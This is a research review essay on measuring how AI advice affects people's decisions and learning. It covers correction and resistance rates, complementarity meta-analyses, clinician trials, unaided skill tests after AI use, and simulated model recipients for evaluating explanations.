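Even an accurate understanding of an accurate text may not lead to a good decision. A homeowner might correctly answer that their policy excludes rising groundwater, then never get round to buying extra cover. Another might remember the exclusion as broader than it is and fail to claim for a flood that the policy covers. *Readability Research* notes that comprehension questions usually come shortly after reading. The flood may come years later, so most comprehension tests would miss both mistakes.

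## The case for testing the decisions people make with AI

Comprehension tests don't measure what people decide, so some researchers score the decisions themselves. They give people questions with known answers, such as whether a hotel review is fake or which diagnosis fits a patient, and count how often people answer correctly with an AI's advice. Some of the advice is wrong, so people have to judge which advice to follow.

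This method requires an answer key, which limits the decisions it can cover. Whether a homeowner should buy flood insurance depends on their savings and dislike of risk, and ten years without a flood wouldn't prove that buying it was a mistake. Experiments therefore tend to test the factual judgments that a decision would be based on.

### Deciding before and after the advice

In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the approach to older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 used this sequence.

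Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice shows which decisions the advice changed, and whether for better or worse. But people may correct some mistakes simply because they get a second look, and this design counts those corrections as benefits of the AI. It also prevents the AI from saving people time, since everyone has to work through the problem on their own first.

Researchers can instead assign people at random to decide with or without the AI. This measures the effect of the help as people would normally use it, seeing the advice from the start. But it doesn't show what a person in the AI group would have answered alone, so a correct answer could be their own or the AI's. Researchers could get the benefits of both designs by adding a group that answers twice and sees no advice in between.

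### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions separately, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI scores 80. The person then sees the AI's answers and may change their own. In 70 cases the two already agree, so assume that nothing changes. The advice matters in the other 30. Researchers summarise what happens there with two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 as "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Plainer names are the correction rate and the resistance rate:

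correction rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

resistance rate = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

If the person accepts 14 of the 20 good corrections and resists 4 of the 10 bad ones, the correction rate is 70% and the resistance rate is 40%. The final score is 60 + 14 + 4 = 78. The AI's help raises the person's score by 8 points, but the two together score lower than the AI would have alone.

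*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which here would take a score of at least 81. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define it in terms of errors, requiring the team's loss to be smaller than that of either the person or the AI alone. Someone who always sided with whichever of the two was right would score 90, but no real person could count on doing that, because it requires knowing which answer is right in every disagreement.

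If both rates are equal, the person gets that share of the 30 disagreements right. Always following the AI gets 20 of them right, so to do better, the person has to choose correctly in more than 67% of them. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, anything above 50% is enough. When the AI is much more accurate, the person has to judge its advice very well to add anything. If the person has no information that distinguishes the AI's good answers from its bad ones, the best policy is to accept them all and score 80.

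### Why agreement is a poor measure

Researchers have often measured reliance by the share of people's final answers that match the AI's. In the example, 90 final answers match: 70 where the person and the AI agreed from the start, 14 good corrections and 6 bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* criticises this measure because it mixes people who followed the advice with people who already held the same view.

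Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer is better but still not enough. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The person in the example switches in 20 of 30 disagreements. A perfect chooser would also switch in 20, accepting all the good corrections and none of the bad ones. Both have the same agreement (90%) and the same switch fraction (67%), but the person in the example scores 78 and the perfect chooser scores 90.

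Even overreliance has more than one definition. The one that Raees and Papangelis call traditional counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice. In the example, the AI is wrong 20 times and the person ends up wrong in 16 of those cases, a rate of 80%. But in 10 of those 16, the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. The resistance rate excludes these 10 cases, which leaves 6 failures in 10. It therefore misses the harm that false reassurance can do, since someone who might have asked a colleague may stop looking once the AI agrees.

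People may trust an AI system because it tends to agree with them. In a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Those studies are limited, however, because 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

### Explanations that persuade

Researchers once hoped that an AI's explanations would help people spot its mistakes. By 2020, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when the AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of these experiments the AI was more accurate alone than the people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, which scored 87% by itself. In an experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, people judging the fat content of meals scored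 46% alone and 74% with the AI, which scored 75% by itself. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation could raise their scores just by persuading them to agree with it more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, which highlighted telling phrases in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. Roughly 100 people in each group completed each task. For the reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

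Every group with AI help scored higher than both the people alone and the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better, but on beer reviews, 70% of people called the AI useful when it came with the best expert explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score.

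Although people and the AI were equally accurate on the book reviews, AI help raised scores there by only 2% in relative terms, compared with 20% on the logic questions. People and the AI tended to get the same reviews wrong, so they could correct fewer of each other's errors.

The AI in this study was a small text classifier, and its explanations were crude compared with what a chatbot can write today. If anything, this makes the finding about persuasion more worrying, because a fluent paragraph can make a wrong answer much more convincing than a few highlighted words can.

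### What 106 experiments found

The complementarity that Bansal and colleagues found turned out to be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could compare accuracy, error and quality scores.

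On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the worked example, the person with AI also falls between the person alone and the AI alone.

The combination fell 0.27 below the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results involved creation, and their average could be zero (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in, so the work divides naturally. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the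 person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. People who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling the AI.

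Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference across the experiments. Almost all of the studies used AI systems far weaker than today's. As AI gets stronger, people working with it will do worse than the AI would alone on more tasks, unless they also get better at judging its advice.

### Too little time to learn

People in most of these experiments had little chance to become better judges. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice round. Participants found out which answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers.

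In studies with feedback, the combination averaged 0.12 above the better partner, and in those without it, 0.17 below. Both averages are compatible with zero, and the difference between them is too, though just barely. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the combination was 0.30 ahead (interval −0.18 to 0.48), while with explanations alone it was 0.31 behind (interval −0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues suggest that people can learn to recognize a trustworthy explanation only if they find out afterwards whether the answer was right.

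This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that differ in other ways too. Bansal and colleagues told workers after each question whether they had been right, but they also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which may explain their results just as well. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues added the meta-analysis's other factors to their model one at a time, but only 24 results combined feedback with explanations.

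Whether an experiment is more realistic with or without feedback depends on the decision. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, so an experiment without feedback would underestimate what that forecaster could do with AI. But a homeowner may wait years to learn whether advice about flood cover was sound, and for decisions like that, experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

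### Advice that repeats what people know

Even accurate advice can mislead someone who doesn't notice what evidence it is based on. For example, a doctor might suspect an infection after reading a blood test, and an AI might then suggest an infection based on the same test. If the doctor treats the AI's suggestion as independent evidence, they count the test twice. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

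Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University built a mathematical model of it, first in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, and then, with data, in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, the person and the AI each hold some clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap simply adds the two bodies of evidence together:

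total evidence = person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Evidence here is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes", and the person answers "yes" if the total evidence is above zero. Trust of 1 means the person gives the AI's evidence full weight.

Suppose a person has nine equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time. An AI's only information is one of those clues. If the person treats its advice as new and gives it full weight, that clue counts twice and the person's accuracy falls to about 79.1%. If the AI has three of the clues, it is more accurate on its own, but the person's accuracy falls further, to about 78.6%. If it has all nine, every clue counts twice, so the balance of evidence is unchanged and the person's accuracy returns to 80%. Someone who recognised the overlap would have stayed at 80% in all three cases.

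So a more capable AI can make a person less accurate, at least for a while. The effect is small, since under the model's formula a person who gives the advice full weight is never more than about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than when working alone. A larger loss would require excessive trust. In the model, some distrust can also protect people from redundant advice, but the same distrust wastes the advice of a strong AI that has new information.

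Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers who had answered alone before consulting one of two AI models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. Workers using OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers using the smaller Llama 3.1 reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama 3.1 alone, a difference too small to show which did better.

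The study clearly explains how redundant advice could do harm, but its experiment provides evidence that people lost more by underusing good advice than by double-counting. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap entirely. The workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed each worker's confidence against the model's record on the question followed it 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning and the rule did not use it.

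### Doctors and cited sources

Studying professionals who make decisions in their own field is a stronger test than studying online workers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own, without being told whether CORA was right.

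The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The correction rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate was 64.6%, so the physicians were neither following CORA blindly nor ignoring it.

Yet they would have scored higher by always following its advice. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. It was right in 171 cases where the physician had been wrong, and wrong in 48 where the physician had been right. By the reasoning in the worked example, the physicians needed both rates to be above 171/219, or 78%, to beat CORA. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either CORA or the physician had it would have reached 94%.

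The cited passages had a strong and lopsided association with what physicians did:

| | Physician saw support in the citations | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right more often when physicians found its citations supportive, so the citations were useful. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

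These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. The study also can't show how much of the 12-point gain came from the AI, because no comparison group took a second look without CORA or with an ordinary search tool. The study used only exam questions for which the system had rated its sources sufficient, so the results may overstate how well it would perform in a clinic.

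*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that knowing a subject helps people judge advice about it. A trial with doctors is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would help patients who used it themselves.

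### Better than whom?

As with the insurance explanations, whether the help looks like a success depends on the comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, with confidence scores (Bansal and colleagues) | 82 | 84 | 89 |
| Bird photographs (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55 | 73 | 69 |
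| Multiple choice with GPT-4o (Kong and colleagues) | 61 (both AI models pooled) | 88 | 85 |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71 | 88 | 83 |

Compared with the person alone, AI help succeeded in all five. Compared with the better partner, it succeeded only for beer and birds.

The person's performance without AI is the right benchmark when a person will make the decision regardless of what the experiment finds. The law may require a doctor's signature, or a homeowner may have to choose their own insurance. A hospital in that position wants to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it, and a gain of 12 points is valuable even if the AI alone could have gained 17. However, people can beat this benchmark just by copying a strong AI's answers. A developer who reports only this comparison could therefore present a system as a good assistant when it is really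 a good substitute for the person.

Comparing a person using AI with the AI alone tests what the person contributes. If people lower the score, as the physicians did, the organisation could let the AI decide, restrict when people may overrule it, or train them to judge its advice. It could also keep people involved for reasons that an exam score doesn't measure, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or taking responsibility for a mistake. The comparison also matters to anyone who relies on people to check AI answers, because checking does little good if the checkers reject as many good answers as bad ones.

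Complementarity is a stricter standard than either comparison. Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a person and an AI together only if the pairing added something, which seems right for a decision that either could make alone. Ferrario and colleagues accept complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable but object to using it as the sole standard. Two poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while still deciding poorly. An overall gain can hide losses for some groups of patients. Because the definition is yes-or-no, a gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, and the hours spent don't count at all. Complementarity is also measured on past cases with known answers, so it can't show whether a doctor should trust the AI about a current patient.

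The meaning of "alone" also needs care. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two separately, a rare clear case of complementarity. But the people in the "human-only" condition already had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, as did the language model. The result therefore shows that the person and the language model each added something to the algorithm and to each other, but not how either would do without the algorithm.

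Developers can't use any of these benchmarks to determine which AI would make the best assistant. Amin and colleagues propose judging an assistant by its marginal value, meaning how much its information could improve decisions beyond what the person could achieve with what they already know. Suppose the AI in the worked example were replaced with another that also scores 80, but is right in all 70 cases that the person gets right, plus 10 more. A perfect chooser would now score only 80 instead of 90, because the person and the new AI are both wrong in all the remaining cases. The two AIs would score the same when tested alone, but the first would be a much better assistant for someone able to judge its advice.

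## The case for testing people after the AI is taken away

A person can make good decisions with an AI and still be no better at making them alone. Some researchers count that as a failure of the help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compare AI systems with a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. A good mentor eventually stops giving solutions, because the student is learning to rely on the mentor instead of learning to code. On this view, help should leave people more capable, so researchers should judge it by an *unaided test*, which people take without the AI after receiving its help.

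### How an unaided test works

Researchers randomly assign people to practise something with or without an AI. They then take the AI away and give everyone the same new problems. Suppose homeowners practise reading insurance policies and, a month later, answer questions about an unfamiliar policy alone. If those who practised with a chatbot get 60% right and the others get 68%, the chatbot's uplift is −8 percentage points, however well its users did during practice.

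A negative uplift doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a skill. If both groups would have scored 60% before practising, the chatbot's users learned nothing while the others improved. A pretest of the same difficulty would show whether people got worse or just missed out on useful practice.

Researchers also have to decide whether to fix the practice time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that AI can affect how long students study as well as how much they learn per minute. A trial that lets students stop when they finish measures both effects together, while one that gives everyone the same 35 minutes measures only learning per minute and misses any harm from students stopping early.

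### Why practice scores mislead

The best-known demonstration is a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, which Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. According to a summary by the vendor iatroX, practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving tutor than without AI. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without it, a result that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports. The tutor group did no better than the pupils who had practised without AI.

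Someone grading by practice scores would have ranked the chatbot above no help, even though it left pupils worse prepared, and would have called the tutor a great success. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against a milder version of this mistake, which is to treat the tutor's avoidance of harm as evidence that it taught anything.

Practice scores are misleading because they include the AI's work. A pupil who copies a solution gets the mark without doing the thinking the exercise was meant to practise. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* calls that thinking "productive struggle" and argues that expertise depends on it. If so, help that removes the most effort could produce the best practice scores and the least learning.

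### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 online participants in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The second experiment also used fractions, while the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

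| | Solved after using AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, with pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(For the controls in experiment 1, Liu and colleagues' project page gives 73%.)

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that check by copying. The analysis kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the controls, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the AI group to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. They also gave the controls a sidebar of solutions they had already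 seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping no longer was.

In all three experiments, the extra skipping by the AI group was about half as large as its shortfall in solved problems. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect less willingness to try rather than less ability. That would be unsurprising, since participants had just lost an easy source of answers and their pay didn't depend on getting anything right. Liu and colleagues consider the loss of persistence a harm in itself, because people who give up don't learn. But they tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

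How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the controls. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups evidently differed in ability or motivation, even though their pretest scores did not differ significantly. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the controls, who had also practised without it. Finding out whether answers do harm that hints don't would require randomly assigning people to receive one or the other.

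### Consultants, apprentices and students

Professionals can also do much better work with AI without learning how to do it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial that 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group began and 487 finished. The researchers designed three data-science tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself, and each consultant attempted two of them. One group had ChatGPT and training in using it, while the other had training in using ordinary web resources. On a scale where zero was the average performance of the firm's data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher than the other group in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

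Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while they have it on. But the test had just five questions, one of which asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. Consultants could have learned a lot about cleaning data in Python without getting better at answering that question. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, said that people retained "little to no knowledge". The current version says only that there is no evidence of a gain, and a five-question test can't support a stronger conclusion.

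*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a larger trial by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some had access to ChatGPT, and the others had no internet access. On two tasks beyond the apprentices' training, ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 31 percentage points. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions without AI to test their understanding of the material. The ChatGPT group did no worse on these questions, and after several tasks it did better.

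The comparison condition may explain much of the difference between these trials. The consultants without ChatGPT could look things up, but the apprentices without AI had no other help when they got stuck. On the hardest tasks, AI made apprentices more likely to submit a substantive answer at all, and someone who gets partway through a task will probably understand it better than someone who gives up. The apprentices were also questioned immediately, about the task they had just done. A harder test would have been to do a similar task alone a week later.

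Contractor and Reyes gave 211 US undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All could use Wikipedia and a library website, and a random group could also use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. When tested again a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their unaided essays higher. Gains faded for students who had ChatGPT write for them, but these were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

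So an ordinary chatbot can help people learn even when nothing stops it from giving answers. These students knew a test was coming and their pay depended on it, which gave them a reason to use the chatbot for explanations. Liu and colleagues' participants had no such reason. No trial has isolated the effect of this difference, but it suggests that unaided test results reflect the situation in which people used the AI as well as the AI itself.

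### Patent lawyers after three months

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but people use AI at work for months. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026) summarises a trial in which the economist David Autor and six Google employees followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Two-thirds of the lawyers got an AI drafting tool. Independent patent attorneys, who didn't know which lawyers had used it, scored the drafts. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that AI access raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

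At the end, the lawyers worked without AI to edit a fictitious, error-filled patent application that an AI had written. Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper, reports that among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafts more than their seniors' drafts. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work became better at it.

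The evidence about juniors is too thin to support that conclusion. Only 91 lawyers completed the editing test. Of the 24 juniors among them, seven had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for juniors is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so they could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, had planned editing tasks both near the start and at the end, but Park's account lists only the one at the end. Without the earlier score, nobody can check whether the seven were already unusually good editors. Google also built the tool and paid for the study, and the participating firms draft patents for Google.

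### A tutor that withholds answers

If copying answers is the problem, developers could build an AI that refuses to give them. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education website Khan Academy, responds to pupils with hints and questions. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned whole year groups either to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions or to continue their usual lessons.

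Pupils in the Khanmigo groups gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year on the district's mathematics test. That is a small improvement, but the programme cost only about $15 per pupil per year. The gain is similar to what other research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Because the programme introduced the exercises and the tutor together, the trial can't show how much the tutor contributed. A group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off would have shown this.

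*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a larger effect for another tutor, Medly, in trials with pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, and those who revised as usual averaged 11.39. But 31% of the pupils who took the pretest missed the final test, and the control group lost more of its members than the Medly group did. If the pupils who dropped out differed between the groups, the 2.56-mark gap could be larger or smaller than Medly's true effect.

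### If the AI will always be there

People who object to unaided tests compare AI to a spreadsheet, which nobody judges by how well accountants add up columns without it. They say that what matters is how well people work with the tools they will have. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* similarly argues that the important comparison is between lawyers who use AI and lawyers who don't. By this standard, the consultants' AI exoskeleton was a success because they could do work with it that they couldn't do before.

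Outages answer this objection less well than they seem to. Suppose AI raises a worker's score by 20 points when it is available, but relying on it lowers their unaided score by 6 points, the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The AI would have to be unavailable more than 77% of the time (20/26) before the worker did worse on average. The loss may not occur at all, since Brosch and colleagues cite a study in which customer-support agents kept their gains during AI outages. But averages are a poor guide where a single failure is disastrous. An airline would want to know whether its pilots can land without the autopilot, even if they almost never have to.

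The need to catch AI errors is a better reason for unaided tests, because it applies while people are using the AI. The lawyers' editing test measured that skill directly by asking them to repair a bad AI draft. The consultants' trial suggests that using AI doesn't automatically teach people where it fails. Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the others that it could solve problems it couldn't. But someone with a low unaided score may still catch the AI's mistakes, since they may recognise a bad answer even if they can't produce a good one. The resistance rate measures the ability to catch mistakes more directly, because people receive the wrong advice while using the AI.

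The objection is strongest for skills that a person will never need again. A homeowner who wants to know whether their policy covers a particular flood has no reason to become good at reading policies, and teaching them how would waste their time. Liu and colleagues accept that people could delegate fractions to a calculator, but argue that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra. This is a good reason to test pupils unaided, but a much weaker reason to test adults who no longer need algebra.

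In a workplace, it may be enough for some people to have the skill. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams using AI for unfamiliar technical work include someone who understands data science and can check the results. Most of the consultants would then not need to pass an unaided test, but the person checking their work would.

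## Replacing the human recipient with a model

A developer who changes an assistant every week can't recruit hundreds of new people to test each version. Some researchers therefore use a *simulated recipient*, a language model that reads the explanation or talks to the assistant and then takes the test in a person's place. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a paid person and 9 cents with a simulated student. At that price, a developer could test every new version or use the score as a reward in training.

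*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) approximates how useful explanations are to people by training one model with them and another without them, then measuring the difference in accuracy. The reasoning is that if an explanation contains something readers need to know, a model that lacks this knowledge should do better after reading it, as a person would.

### The procedure

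To compare insurance explanations A and B without human readers, a researcher could:

1. choose a model that often gets the flood questions wrong when it has only the policy;
2. ask it the questions with only the policy, and score its answers against the answer key;
3. start a new conversation, add explanation A, and ask the same questions, then do the same with B;
4. calculate the uplift from each explanation.

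Models have one advantage over people as recipients. A model keeps no memory of an earlier conversation unless someone supplies it, so researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the help instead of using separate groups. The model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers still need to repeat each question.

Choosing the model is the hard part. If it answers 98% of the questions correctly from the policy alone, no explanation can add more than 2 points, and A and B will look equally useless. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports this problem in a task where models identified people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well unaided that explanations could add little, and the paper leaves the task out of its main results.

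Some researchers adjust for the room available by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with help − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 55% to 75% is a normalised gain of 44%, and a rise from 90% to 94% is one of 40%. But the adjustment doesn't make a test useful if the recipient can already answer almost every question. If it gets 98 of 100 questions right unaided, one more correct answer gives a normalised gain of 50%.

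A model recipient can also be too weak to use the help. Even one that scores the same as people may make different mistakes. A small model might know what groundwater is but lose track of an exception to an exception, while a homeowner might follow the exceptions but not know what groundwater is. An explanation that fixes the model's mistakes would then do little for the homeowner.

### Help that gives the answer away

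If an explanation opens with "your flood is covered", the recipient can copy the answer. That may be all the homeowner wants, but the score no longer shows whether the explanation conveyed how the policy works, and a tutor that gives away solutions could get the highest score.

One approach is to remove the help before the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gave a student model explanations during training but not during testing, much like testing people without help. Another is to drop the cases in which the assistant gave the answer away. Dou and colleagues excluded 23 of 450 mathematics conversations that ended after one exchange, mostly because the tutor had revealed the solution immediately. Such exclusions can distort a comparison between models, since these removed 17 of the 50 conversations with Phi-3 medium, a small model, and only one of the 50 with GPT-4o.

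Researchers can also measure leaks separately. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether teacher models had revealed confidential information that made a student model's problem trivial. No more than 5% of the teachers' messages leaked such information, and teachers that hadn't been given the answer leaked least. Reporting the leak rate beside the uplift seems better than dropping the leaked cases without mention, since it's useful to know how often a tutor gives answers away.

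### Predicting what a model will do

*Simulatability* is a special case in which the thing to be understood is itself a model. The recipient reads the model's explanation of one answer and predicts its other answers. The answer key is the model's actual answers, right or wrong, so researchers can produce it just by running the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, predicting the model's answer to a given input, from *counterfactual simulation*, predicting the model's answer to an altered question after seeing its answer and explanation for the original.

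In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible gain.

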